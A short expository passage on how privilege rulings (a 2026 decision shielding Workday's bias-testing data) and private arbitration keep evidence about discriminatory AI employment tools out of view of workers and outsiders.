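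Outsiders may also be unable to see a company's own tests. In May 2026, a magistrate judge ruled that attorney-client privilege protected Workday's bias-testing data, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*. BNN Bloomberg's *Meta lawsuit highlights issues on discriminatory AI tools* (2026) reports that employees often do not know how their employer used AI, and that many have agreed to private arbitration, which can make evidence from one worker's case unavailable to the next.
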